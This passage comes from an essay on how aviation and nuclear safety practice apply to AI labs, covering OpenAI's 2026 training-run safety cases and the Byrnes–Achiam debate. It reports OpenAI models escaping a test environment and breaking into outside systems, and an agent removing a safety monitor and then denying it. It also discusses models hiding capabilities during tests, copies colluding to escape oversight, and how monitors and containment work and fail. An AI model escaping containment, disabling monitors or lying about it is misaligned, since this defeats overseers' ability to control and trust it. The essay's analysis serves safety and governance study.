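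In April 2020, the FAA wrote on its *Airworthiness Certification* page that the MAX had "minor changes" from the previous 737, but by July 2025 it called them "major changes" on its website.

### What investigators recovered

Over 18 months, the House committee's staff obtained about 600,000 pages of records, held two dozen official interviews and heard from numerous whistleblowers. They found, among other things, that the chief engineer of the MAX programme had approved MCAS without fully understanding it, which a regulator relying on his approval would not have learned.

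The Indonesian investigation traced the false readings to a refurbished sensor that a mechanic had fitted to the aircraft the day before the first crash. On the next flight, the readings caused MCAS to push the nose down, but a third pilot in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew to cut power to the controls that MCAS was moving. They landed safely. The captain entered the warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention that the crew had cut the power. The next day's crew therefore did not know what had saved the earlier flight, and MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea.

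Investigators traced the sensor to a repair company in Florida, which later lost its FAA certificate. The investigators rejected the photographs that the mechanic had supplied as proof of the repair because they showed a different aircraft.

The findings led to changes. In its review of the MAX's return to service, the FAA (2021) treated reliance on a single sensor and the repeated commands as separate safety issues. Since 2022, manufacturers have had to investigate any allegation that they interfered with their delegated employees and report the result to the FAA, and those employees may speak to FAA officials at any time. In 2024, a panel of 24 experts ordered by Congress made 53 further recommendations to Boeing and the FAA.

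Anthropic's proposal has a similar weakness. Its evaluator would get "reasonable responses to relevant questions", but an evaluator who does not know that a safeguard exists cannot ask what happens when it fails. Whistleblower protection, which Anthropic also proposes, would help because insiders can volunteer information that nobody has asked for.

### How far the nuclear analogy goes

Amodei expects that the most powerful AI systems may one day resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials" more than aircraft, and would then need stricter measures. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many concern arms races, treaties and international inspectors. A smaller, newer group covers domestic safety regulation, often drawing on aviation, medicines and finance as well.

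The domestic proposals are the ones closest to safety engineering. Researchers recommend that:

- developers show that certain risks stay below limits set in advance, rather than waiting for a regulator to prove danger
- a single outside body has a clear mandate and deep technical expertise of its own
- oversight covers development and testing as well as deployment
- developers decide beforehand which events they will report
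- the law makes developers liable for catastrophes, perhaps with compulsory insurance and a cap, as it does for nuclear operators

Hatz describes this group as quite optimistic about building on proven methods. That may be partly because the review includes only works that engage closely with a nuclear case and make recommendations for AI, so critics who simply reject the comparison are less likely to appear.

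AI differs from nuclear technology mainly in that it is software and hard to monitor, it changes very quickly, private companies lead its development, and governments do not agree on its dangers as they did after Hiroshima. These differences matter most for treaties. An inspector looking for a secret foreign programme has a much harder job with software than with uranium, but a domestic regulator knows where the labs are and can demand entry.

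Speed is a serious problem for domestic regulators too. In the five years that the FAA spent on the 737 MAX, a lab under Anthropic's proposal would publish ten risk reports. Stelling and colleagues add that older industries improved safety by learning from accidents, which is a poor approach if the first accident could be irreversible. A regulator could respond by checking less for each model, or by approving the company and its procedures as well as the individual model. Britain already does some of the latter when it licenses nuclear sites.

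Hatz thinks an analogy can be useful without supplying a template, because it can also show what will fail. For instance, most scholars who examined the idea of an International Atomic Energy Agency for AI concluded that it could not simply copy the original.

### Auditing the whole company

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors read a company's confidential records and interview its staff to examine its models, computer security, internal uses of AI and how its managers make safety decisions. Such an audit could show whether a company keeps its written commitments, which SaferAI's grades cannot. The two projects are not fully independent, because two of the SaferAI assessors are among the paper's many co-authors.

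The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. Level 1 matches the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for frontier AI in general. Their near-term goal for the leading companies is level 2, where auditors see more confidential information, rely less on what the company tells them and look at risks across the company. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues say levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, technically or organisationally.

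In the 737 MAX case, the panel found that Boeing had withheld key information. Only a level 4 audit could rule out an AI lab doing the same, though a level 2 audit might catch it, particularly if the auditors spoke to the right engineer.

Each audit report would also list the assumptions it depends on and expire when one of them stopped being true, for instance when the lab changed a model's safeguards. Between full audits, software would monitor for such changes. This suits AI better than a certificate that stays valid for years, but it works only if the lab discloses changes promptly or the software detects them.

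To keep standards up, Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of American company accounts. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They also want waiting periods for people moving between labs and audit firms, and ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the labs.

### What experienced regulators and investigators would add

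A written rule can require a lab to disclose a new safeguard. An experienced certification engineer would then ask which inputs the safeguard depends on, what happens if one is wrong, and whether the people who approved it could explain it. Asking those questions about MCAS early enough might have exposed its reliance on one sensor.

Regulators also have to judge how much scrutiny a change deserves, as the FAA did when it treated the 737 MAX as an amended version of the 737. Anthropic's proposal requires a new report when a model is "materially more capable" or has "materially weaker safeguards". A lab in a hurry will tend to interpret "materially" narrowly. A safety engineer who has seen manufacturers describe large changes as small ones is better placed to object.

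Accident investigators would bring a distrust of tidy records. Anthropic proposes giving labs 15 days to report a critical incident, but its proposed rules for developers don't provide for an independent body to investigate one. A lab's report could be accurate but omit the crucial detail, as the Lion Air captain's log entry did. After an AI agent broke into another company's systems, an investigator would want the exact version of the model, its instructions, the full record of its actions, and the alerts that staff saw or ignored. The investigator would also want the lab to preserve all this before anyone updated the model.

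Experience alone would not be enough. The FAA had plenty and still misunderstood MCAS. Few aviation inspectors could judge whether a test of a language model was sound. Most people qualified to do so work at labs, and Khan warns that a government evaluator would struggle to match their pay and would need strict conflict-of-interest rules for those it hired. A mixed team is more realistic, in which machine-learning researchers examine the model and former regulators or investigators examine the company.

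Amodei has since called for independent evaluators to work inside the labs, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Such evaluators would be more likely to hear about a late change than someone who reads a report every six months. Boeing's delegated staff also worked inside the company, but they were Boeing employees rather than independent evaluators.

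## OpenAI's 2026 safety cases for training runs

In July 2026, OpenAI's models got out of an internal test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August. It stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October because a research model had again reached the internet.

OpenAI published its guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, on 28 September, during the second pause. The company says labs should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. A model in such a run may write code and use tools, so it can do damage before anyone has decided to release it. Feakins and colleagues had criticised AI safety cases for concentrating on release, and OpenAI's guidelines apply them earlier, during training.

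OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and does not claim that it can already write them. It says they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power because of "the emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability", meaning that a more capable model may do things its predecessor never did.

That is a good reason to be cautious about any claim about the model. Aircraft engineers freeze a design before they certify it, but a training run is meant to change the model, so the authors have to argue about a system that does not exist yet. The setting is easier to describe than a released product's, because the lab builds it and no outside customers use it. But the complexity of models does not explain the gaps in the rest of the guidelines. OpenAI could state how much risk it will accept, or let an outsider block a run, without understanding its models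 any better.

### The guidelines and their counterparts

*OpenAI Releases AI Training Safety Guidelines*, an article by Bu Shuqing for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, lists the main provisions. OpenAI was already applying them and expected to revise them over the following weeks.

| OpenAI's provision | Closest counterpart | What the counterpart adds |
|---|---|---|
| Safety documents before a run starts or continues | The written safety justification for modifying a British nuclear plant | A regulator outside the company |
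| A dissenting report on those documents | Independent review of a safety analysis | More independence where the potential harm is greater |
| A veto for each senior reviewer | The FAA's power to withhold a type certificate | The FAA does not work for the manufacturer |
| An automatic pause if nobody answers an urgent alert | Automatic shutdown of a reactor | The shutdown does not wait to see whether anyone answers |
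| Safety in the performance reviews of the leaders responsible | A nuclear licence holder's responsibility for its site | Legal duties |
| Published investigations of serious incidents | Air accident reports | Investigators from outside the company |

The safety cases must cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. For alignment training, people and automated tools check the training data and adjust the graders that score the model's attempts. AI agents also look for tasks on which a model could score highly by cheating, and fix them.

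OpenAI also wants to track how often a model recognises a test and changes its behaviour. This would give a lab a rough, partial estimate of the chance that a model hides its ability during a test, which is the probability missing from the nerve-agent example. The estimate would leave out cases where the model hid that it had recognised the test.

For containment, OpenAI wants several layers of security around the sandbox and its host computers, and testers continually trying to break through them. It also wants tamper-proof records of everything agents do in training, tests and internal use. These records would work like a flight recorder, and would be much harder to leave incomplete than the 737 MAX captain's log entry.

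The monitoring should catch as many cases as possible of the kinds of misbehaviour OpenAI already knows about. Like a fault tree, it therefore leaves out problems nobody thought of. A monitor that misses very little also tends to raise more false alarms, and Carlucci and colleagues warned that staff may remove alarms that never seem to catch anything.

According to ifeng.com's *OpenAI Proposes Safety Principles for Frontier AI Training* (2026), OpenAI also wants to be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, for example where it generated training data or graded another model. Aviation has long kept similar records for parts such as the 737 MAX's faulty sensor. An airline can replace a bad sensor, but if a misaligned model has graded millions of another model's answers, its influence is spread through the other model's parameters, and the lab may have to repeat the training.

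### Dissent and vetoes

Once the training team has written its safety documents, a colleague checks them for flaws and writes a report that includes a separate estimate of the risk. The team must respond to the report. Bu doesn't make clear whether the colleague must come from a different team. Someone who shares a manager and a deadline with the training team has less freedom to object. The report resembles the "risk case" that Clymer and colleagues proposed, except that they wanted outsiders to write it.

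The documents then go to the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can stop the run. This partly fills a gap that Carlucci and colleagues found in the labs' public documents, in which the labs named nobody to pause a coding agent.

Three vetoes give less protection than they appear to, because the reviewers' mistakes are not independent. The reviewers read the same documents and work for the same company, often towards the same launch date. Suppose each would wrongly accept a bad safety case one time in five. If their mistakes were independent, all three would accept it only once in 125 times (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2), but the real figure could be much closer to one in five.

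The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times report, describes how two employees warned top executives months before the July incident. The executives told them that tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible to release the models on time. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems. Under the new guidelines, a training team would have to answer such a warning if it appeared in a dissenting report, but the team would still have a launch deadline to meet.

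OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers within days of publishing the guidelines. They included Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety cases programme, and Tomek Korbak, one of the five researchers behind most of the AI safety case papers on the York group's list. An OpenAI spokesperson said the three had broken company rules on access to sensitive information, according to ifeng.com's *A Resignation Letter from an OpenAI Veteran* (2026).

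Korbak, Wang and Balesni dispute this. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they say they acted within the company's norms and that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. Outsiders can't easily judge which account is right. Either way, if the remaining staff are afraid, the dissenting reports will be milder.

The guidelines also require OpenAI to give auditors enough access to check whether a safety case is valid. On 12 September, Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, promised to give independent evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, and the letter asks the company to keep that promise. An auditor with that access could read the dissenting report and ask its author what had been left out.

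### How quickly a run stops

OpenAI's automatic pause works like the timer on the pressure tank. If nobody acknowledges an urgent alert within a set time, the run stops.

This rule would probably not have stopped the run that led to the September pause, because it covers unanswered alerts and somebody had answered this one. According to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *OpenAI Publishes Three-Stage Safety Measures for AI in Development* (2026), the monitoring system detected the problem within 15 minutes and a person began to look at it three minutes later, but the job ran for about two and a half hours after the alert. Carlucci and colleagues had warned of this kind of delay.

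OpenAI described a better arrangement in *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November. If monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, the system now stops the job automatically and alerts the security team. This is closer to a relief valve, which responds directly to pressure. A central system, the Control Room, can also stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, whether or not the researchers built a stop function into their programs. If the Control Room fails, frontier research jobs stop too. Many reactors follow the same principle, with control rods that drop into the core when the power holding them up is lost.

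The 35 seconds start at the order to stop, not when the problem begins. The table shows how much an agent could do over the whole period if it ran one command every ten seconds, detection took 15 minutes and, in the last two cases, stopping it took 35 seconds.

| What happens after the alert | Total time | Commands |
|---|---|---|
| The job runs for another two and a half hours, as in September | 2 hours 45 minutes | 990 |
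| A person looks after three minutes and orders a stop at once | 18 minutes 35 seconds | 111 |
| The system stops the job automatically | 15 minutes 35 seconds | 93 |

With an automatic stop, detection takes nearly all the remaining time, so OpenAI would gain more from noticing problems sooner than from reducing the 35 seconds to zero, which it is also working on. The 35 seconds can still matter in a large run. OpenAI has used 10,000 agents together on one mathematical problem, and at the same pace that many would run 35,000 commands in 35 seconds.

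OpenAI also plans to pause every affected run if someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security hole. Aviation authorities do something similar when they ground all aircraft of one type.

### Investigating what went wrong

OpenAI's guidelines require researchers to look for the cause of a serious incident by experiment. They can repeat part of the training with one element removed. They can also put the model back in the same situation many times to see how often it misbehaves, which crash investigators cannot do with a flight. If the model misbehaved in 30 of 1,000 repetitions, they would know that the incident was not a freak event.

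During the investigation, employees can ask to see the original records. OpenAI promises to tell affected outsiders as soon as possible, and to publish the findings and any changes to its procedures once the investigation ends. Under its disclosure policy, any employee can propose an incident for publication, and an internal safety advisory group settles any disagreements. The company also says it investigates safeguard failures that caused no harm.

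American air accident reports set a high standard for such publications. *We Know What It Looks Like When a Problem Is Being Treated*, an essay critical of AI companies, cites two that are each nearly two hundred pages long. The reports are also independent, which is harder to copy. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research set a good precedent by publishing their own report on the July incident, but OpenAI's guidelines do not give outsiders a standing right to investigate.

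### From the training run to the public

The November post divides a model's life into three stages, with different safeguards for each.

| Stage | Who uses the model | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in isolated environments | Containment and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Staff, in their ordinary work | Alignment, filters and monitoring |
| External deployment | Customers | Alignment, filters and later investigation of misuse |

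Before a model moves to the next stage, OpenAI reviews the model and the safeguards. If the evidence is not good enough, the company may stop training or hold back the release. OpenAI says it cannot yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm during research. Once staff use a model in their work, however, the model can reach the internet and the company's internal messages and source code, and the safety argument depends much more on alignment.

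Nihon Jiji Shimbun reports that OpenAI treats this move as a major change in risk. The public would hardly notice it, since nothing has been released. York's criticism of safety cases that begin at release applies strongly here, because a misaligned model could damage the company's own safeguards months before customers see it.

During research, OpenAI contains its models in three layers: a sandbox that limits what the model may do, a virtual machine that separates the job from the computer it runs on, and a network boundary that blocks the internet. After the September incident, OpenAI added blocks in two independent layers, a sensible precaution against common-cause failure.

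Teams of OpenAI's strongest models test the barriers by trying to break out. They are probably the best available stand-ins for the model being contained, but models built by the same company from similar data may all overlook the same weaknesses. Human testers or another company's model would add some diversity.

The November post describes the safeguards in much more detail than the September one. A safety case would also have to explain why those safeguards are sufficient together. OpenAI promises to publish its investigations, but the safety cases go to internal overseers and auditors, so the public may never see the argument that a particular run is safe.

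### David Robinson's criticism

David Robinson led the drafting of OpenAI's current safety framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier launches. He left after three and a half years and explained why in *The Atlantic* on 3 October, five days after OpenAI published its guidelines.

*OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Robinson wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error" but that this no longer works as AI becomes more capable. Companies that learn from failures need the failures to be small. He wants AI companies to copy nuclear plants' layers of backup and slow planning, so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster.

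According to Wallstreetcn's *OpenAI's "Veteran of Twelve Reigns" Resigns in Protest*, a sensational Chinese-language retelling of Robinson's essay, he also wrote that, as far as he knew, he had never had a colleague with practical experience of keeping aircraft safe or running a reactor without a meltdown. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," Robinson wrote. Heidy Khlaaf, who had audited nuclear plants, left OpenAI in 2021, before he arrived.

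OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring. It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage.

These measures address several of the failures Robinson described, but not his main complaint, which is that OpenAI has a culture of rushing from one launch to the next and leaving too little time for care. The reply also does not address his point about missing expertise. There is some evidence that OpenAI does not care only about launches, since it had paused its most capable models and, on 28 September, confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company gave safety as the reason.

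Some online commenters suggested that people who resign from AI companies on principle should disclose how much they have earned from their shares. That is a reasonable question about motives, but it has little bearing on Robinson's strongest example, the job that ran for two and a half hours after the alert, because OpenAI itself reported the delay.

Robinson also recommended that before developers build much stronger systems, researchers develop a science for making sure that models behave safely when nobody is watching. Older industries cannot help with this problem. Nuclear engineers, for example, never had to solve it, because a reactor does not behave better during an inspection.

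### No stated limit and no outside veto

Robinson concluded that the pressure for safety has to come from outside the companies. OpenAI's senior staff currently decide whether a run is safe enough, and the guidelines set no maximum level of risk.

Suppose the training team estimates the chance of a serious escape at 1 in 10,000, and the estimate in the dissenting report is 1 in 100. If the company had set a limit of 1 in 100,000, the run would fail on either estimate and the reviewers would not need to settle the disagreement. If the limit were 1 in 1,000, the run would pass only on the training team's estimate, so the reviewers would know that the decision depended on which estimate they accepted. Without a limit, each reviewer has to use their own, and an auditor cannot tell whether the company applied the same standard to the next run.

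More recently, on 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Developers would show that their safeguards are adequate before crossing each limit. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the proposal specifies neither the threshold nor how a lab would pass.

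OpenAI chose not to release Astra, but because the veto sits inside the company, it might choose differently next time without needing a regulator's agreement. Jasper Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives OpenAI credit for the decision but argues that a private company should not be the one to make it.

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls on governments to strengthen the public institutions that test models before release, but that would not necessarily cover training. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote in May 2026 to meet Californian and European law, mostly doesn't cover training either. It applies to models that OpenAI has released, and to internal use only in some cases. California can fine a developer for violating its framework, but a broken promise about a training run might not count as a violation.

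### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

The other two labs have made commitments that resemble parts of OpenAI's guidelines. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an early comparison of three companies' policies, found that all three already set conditions for halting development if safeguards were inadequate.

According to *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison, Google DeepMind said that when a model reached an alert threshold, internal bodies such as its AGI Safety Council would review and approve the response plan. OpenAI now wants documents before every frontier reinforcement learning run, whether or not the model has shown a warning sign. Google DeepMind's approach takes less work, but it depends on tests that detect in time when a model reaches the threshold.

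Anthropic's 2025 policy called for an "affirmative case" that identified the main risks from models with misaligned goals and explained how the company had reduced them to acceptable levels. This is effectively a safety case. Anthropic has since put more weight on its risk reports.

On 30 November 2026, Amodei added a 14-day waiting period after training a model that advances the frontier, during which Anthropic will not use the model for research on making future models more capable. He explained that even a short delay gives researchers more time to study a new model and stops it from immediately improving the next one (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Today's AI safety posts*).

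An auditor could check a 14-day wait from computer records, which is much easier than judging a safety case. But the wait ends on schedule whatever the researchers have found, unless somebody extends it.

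## The dispute over whether high-reliability engineering transfers to AGI

OpenAI researcher Joshua Achiam recommended the methods of older industries before his colleague David Robinson did. In 2021 Achiam wrote on Twitter that AI developers would "get there" by adopting the safety practices common in other engineering professions. He worried about existential risk, but thought that others who shared the worry were making "one of the dumbest mistakes" by rejecting those practices wholesale. In 2022 he added that researchers should "sit down and actually write a damn specification". He pictured hundreds of pages describing how an AI should behave in various uses and how much error was acceptable in each.

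The argument is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as a capable person. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, replied to Achiam in February 2026 in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*

Achiam had studied aerospace engineering and physics, according to ifeng.com, though a degree is not the practical experience that Robinson found missing at OpenAI. He led a team that promoted OpenAI's mission of making AGI benefit everyone. The company disbanded the team in early 2026 and made him "chief futurist", according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. He had left by August, Axios reported in *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

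### How engineers build something that has to work

Byrnes, a physicist, worked from 2015 to 2021 at an engineering firm where his colleagues built guidance systems for nuclear missiles and a sensor for the Parker Solar Probe, a spacecraft that flies through the sun's outer atmosphere. He did early design work on other projects and says he is not really an expert, but he saw how his colleagues worked. The table applies the main parts of his description to the pressure tank and to an AGI that runs a company.

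| What the engineers need | Pressure tank | AGI that runs a company |
|---|---|---|
| A known purpose in every situation that matters | Stop the pump before the pressure reaches the limit | Unknown, because the company may do things nobody has thought of |
| A known environment | Temperatures, loads, possible sabotage | A world that AGIs may have changed |
| A model that predicts performance from the parts | Wall thickness and steel strength give the bursting pressure | No theory that leads from a network's parameters to its decisions |
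| Tests that return data to check the model | How far the wall stretches at each pressure | Safe tests only in settings unlike the real one |

The tests also have to show whether the engineers' model is right. Suppose the model predicts that the tank wall will stretch by 2 millimetres at a certain pressure, and the engineers measure 3. The tank would pass a simple test because it has not burst, but the engineers now know that their model has left something out. Most AI evaluations have no such prediction to compare with the result.

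Engineers also run realistic full-scale tests, check every step of construction and analyse near misses. They need colleagues who take care even when nobody is watching.

### An AI that nobody can write a specification for

Byrnes imagines using an AGI to make $250 billion. An obvious way would be to have it found and run an innovative company, as Jeff Bezos did. When Bezos started Amazon in 1994, nobody could have given him a specification for a cloud computing business, because nobody had thought of one. The engineers at Byrnes's old firm, by contrast, knew that a sensor had to measure a certain quantity every so many milliseconds, within stated limits on noise and drift.

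An AGI of this kind would be valuable because nobody could write down in advance what it should do. Byrnes also expects AGIs to make too many decisions, too quickly, for people to judge whether each one was good, so checking them afterwards would not make up for the missing specification.

In the comments on Byrnes's post, an engineer who had developed critical systems for human spaceflight asked whether the specification should cover the training data instead. Specifying the data resembles EASA's learning assurance for aircraft and would give engineers something to inspect, but nobody can collect representative data from a kind of business that does not exist yet.

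### A system that has to work the first time

Byrnes nevertheless thinks that AGI will need something like high-reliability engineering. His colleagues could expose their sensor to heat and radiation on the ground, but its first real trial was in the sun's atmosphere, where they could not fix it. Researchers can likewise run safe tests on AGIs. But AGIs have to behave well the first time they are spreading around the world and could take power permanently, and there may be no second attempt. Byrnes considers the engineers' practices the minimum needed to make such a task "very difficult" instead of "hopeless".

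He does not know what those practices would look like for AGI, but he guesses that the specification and tests would cover the system's motives or disposition rather than particular actions.

Byrnes therefore agrees with Achiam that AI needs engineering discipline. Like the systems safety engineer who complained in a forum post about the profession's absence, he also thinks existing frameworks won't transfer cleanly. But he rejects Achiam's belief that developers could simply adopt existing practices, and he thinks researchers who write long specifications are wasting their time. He directs the charge of carelessness at OpenAI and its competitors, which he thinks lack the ability, culture, time and generally even the desire to do this work.

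A commenter who had worked on large cloud systems argued that beyond about 99.9% reliability, each further improvement costs far more money and forces the company to delay or give up far more features. A lab that pursued such reliability alone could lose to one that did not.

### Rules about what an AI must not do

Several commenters argued that engineers don't have to specify everything a system does if they can specify what must never happen. One cited STPA, which starts by identifying unacceptable losses, and another pointed out that the law already prohibits the human Jeff Bezos from doing certain things.

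Byrnes had anticipated the objection. If developers train an AGI to follow the letter of a list of prohibitions, it will find loopholes, however long the list is. For example, an AGI forbidden to spend more than $10,000 without approval could make a hundred payments of $9,900. If developers instead train it to follow the spirit of the rules, Byrnes thinks a 300-page list is no better than the single rule "Don't do bad things". With either the list or the single rule, the AGI would have to understand and respect what people meant, and nobody knows how to guarantee that.

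This is a good answer to anyone who expects a longer list to make an AGI obedient, but a list has other uses. People disagree about what is bad, and OpenAI argues in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which discusses its own rules for models, that intelligence alone cannot settle which values should give way to which. If the only rule is to be "helpful and safe", the model makes those choices, and the public has nothing specific to dispute and auditors have nothing specific to test.

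Byrnes's answer also assumes that the AGI itself has to obey the prohibition, whereas a relief valve works whatever the pump does. One commenter proposed engineering the physical resources an AGI needs, for instance with an isolated switch that cuts the power to its data centre. Engineers understand switches far better than they understand neural networks, so they could make a strong safety case for the switch. But it would protect people only while the AGI ran in places they controlled, and if somebody used it in time. Byrnes worries most about a situation in which millions of AGIs are already at work around the world.

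### Testing in small steps

Another objection is that AI improves gradually, so developers can correct small mistakes before they face large ones. Byrnes replies that the final step would still be too different from the earlier ones, because no safe test environment reproduces the situation of AGIs that can invent technologies, coordinate with one another and keep learning for long periods. He expects superintelligence to arrive more suddenly than most people do, but says his argument doesn't depend on this.

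He compares this with the old fear that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Testing a bomb a tenth as powerful, then one a fifth as powerful, would not show that the full-sized one was safe.

The comparison is fair if the only result of each test is that the atmosphere did not ignite. Small tests could help physicists who had a theory of how the heating grows with bomb size, since they could compare the theory's predictions with measurements. Gradual progress in AI could help in the same way if researchers had a theory of how a model's behaviour changes as it becomes more capable. Without one, a run of harmless models is weaker evidence about a much more capable successor.

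### Reliability and robustness

One commenter thought Byrnes was asking too much of engineering. Safer cars don't solve every problem traffic causes, the commenter argued, and a model that succeeded 99.99% of the time at a narrow security task could still be a big part of the solution.

Byrnes answered by distinguishing reliability from robustness. He gives the example of a car that engineers have tested only on a warm, dry indoor track at less than 10 kilometres an hour. It might work 99.99% of the time there, but only 10% of the time, or never, at high speed in cold rain. He calls the car reliable because it works dependably in the conditions where engineers tested it, whereas a robust car would also keep working when the conditions changed. He is willing to believe that developers can make language models very reliable, but he considers the models much less robust. After years of work,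 he writes, nobody has made one that users cannot "jailbreak", or trick into ignoring its restrictions.

The difference matters even if unfamiliar situations are rare. Suppose a model handles 99.99% of ordinary requests correctly but only 10% of unusual ones, and one request in 1,000 is unusual. It fails on about one in 1,000 requests overall, ten times the rate measured in tests on ordinary requests. If the lab raises the model's accuracy on ordinary requests to 99.999%, total failures fall by only about 9%, because about 90% of them come from the unusual requests.

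Aviation regulators limit the conditions in which a neural network may operate, so that it doesn't need to be robust outside them. Another commenter suggested doing the same with very capable AI by confining it to jobs such as proving theorems or writing software in a sandbox. The engineering effort would then go mainly into reliably keeping it within those limits. Byrnes objects to such plans because companies have an enormous incentive to build AI that can run a business by itself for years.

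### Many AIs checking one another

Engineers often build reliable systems from unreliable parts. A commenter who had worked on distributed computer systems proposed doing the same with AIs. If 99.9% of the AIs in a data centre are aligned, or all of them are aligned 99.9% of the time, the problem starts to look like building a trustworthy institution from fallible people, and the aligned AIs could police the others.

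But copies of one model share a cause of failure, their training, so a request that misleads one may mislead them all. A misaligned copy might also persuade the others to join it, the failure Clymer had considered. The commenter acknowledged the related problem of who would oversee the monitoring AIs.

Using additional models as checks is more useful against scattered mistakes than against a goal the models share. A second model may catch an instruction that the first one misread, but if every copy aims to escape oversight, adding copies only adds more models that will collude to do so.

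### OpenAI's revised Model Spec

Since 2024, OpenAI has published a Model Spec that describes how its models should behave. It is fairly close to the document Achiam wanted, although OpenAI presents it as a target for behaviour rather than a set of error tolerances. In March 2026 the company argued that clear rules matter more as models become more capable, because ambiguity then does more harm.

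On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to understand human values so that they can use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. OpenAI also removed most of the detailed guidance on style, and models now adapt their style to what people prefer, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

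OpenAI changed its Model Spec less than the new headings suggest, so the update does not show that OpenAI has accepted Byrnes's argument against long specifications. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found the absolute limits unchanged and the order of authority among instructions essentially the same. The document still consists mainly of rules, and OpenAI added several pages on how to use context, such as a user's history.

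The revision addresses Byrnes's problem of letter and spirit. OpenAI warns against a model that takes instructions only literally and against one that "privately decides" what a person really wants. It wants the model to point out what the user may have overlooked and leave the decision to them. That works for an angry email, one of OpenAI's examples, but an AGI making thousands of business decisions an hour could not consult someone about each one.

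A new section of OpenAI's Model Spec also requires the model to support oversight, correction and shutdown. Byrnes guessed that a useful specification might describe a disposition, as this section does. It doesn't supply the understanding he considers essential, because OpenAI describes the Model Spec as "an interface, not an implementation". OpenAI says its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a week before the revision, the company had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied it.

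OpenAI had measured how well its models followed the earlier version, using 596 prompts that covered every section on text conversations (Guo and Wolfe, 2026, *Introducing Model Spec Evals*). GPT-4o followed it on 72% of the prompts, GPT-5 Thinking on 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87%. GPT-5 Thinking graded the answers, including its own, though the researchers checked the grading instructions against human judgements.

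The scores count minor and serious failures equally, so they don't mean that one answer in eight is dangerous. But they still fall far short of an engineering tolerance. Even a perfect score on 596 prompts would show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate was below about 1 in 200. The prompts were simple everyday requests rather than attempts to trick the model, so the test measured reliability but provided little evidence about robustness.

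### What evidence could settle

Part of the dispute arises because Achiam and Byrnes have different kinds of AI in mind. Achiam wrote about specifications for "various application areas". A hospital could write one for an AI that summarises patient records, because doctors know what a good summary contains. Byrnes's argument about Bezos would not apply to that system. Byrnes has in mind an AI that chooses its own line of business. He doubts that it will be a language model, because language models have trouble with very long contexts and do not keep learning as people do.

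This also explains why success with current models has not settled the argument. A commenter noted that safety work on products like ChatGPT already consists largely of writing an ever longer specification. Some people expect that trend to continue, but Byrnes expects AGI to break it.

Whether companies will build the machine Byrnes describes depends more on markets and governments than on engineering. Engineers can apply much of what his colleagues did if companies limit the most capable AI to narrow, controlled jobs, but they will need the theory he says is missing if AI is given companies to run.

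Researchers can already measure some of the other disputed points, including how quickly a model's compliance falls as situations become less like its training, and how often copies of a model make the same mistake. OpenAI could also train two versions of a model, one on detailed rules and one on the five values, and compare them in situations that neither was trained on. If one did much better, OpenAI would know which kind of document to write for similar models, but it would need to know why that version did better before relying on the result for an AGI.
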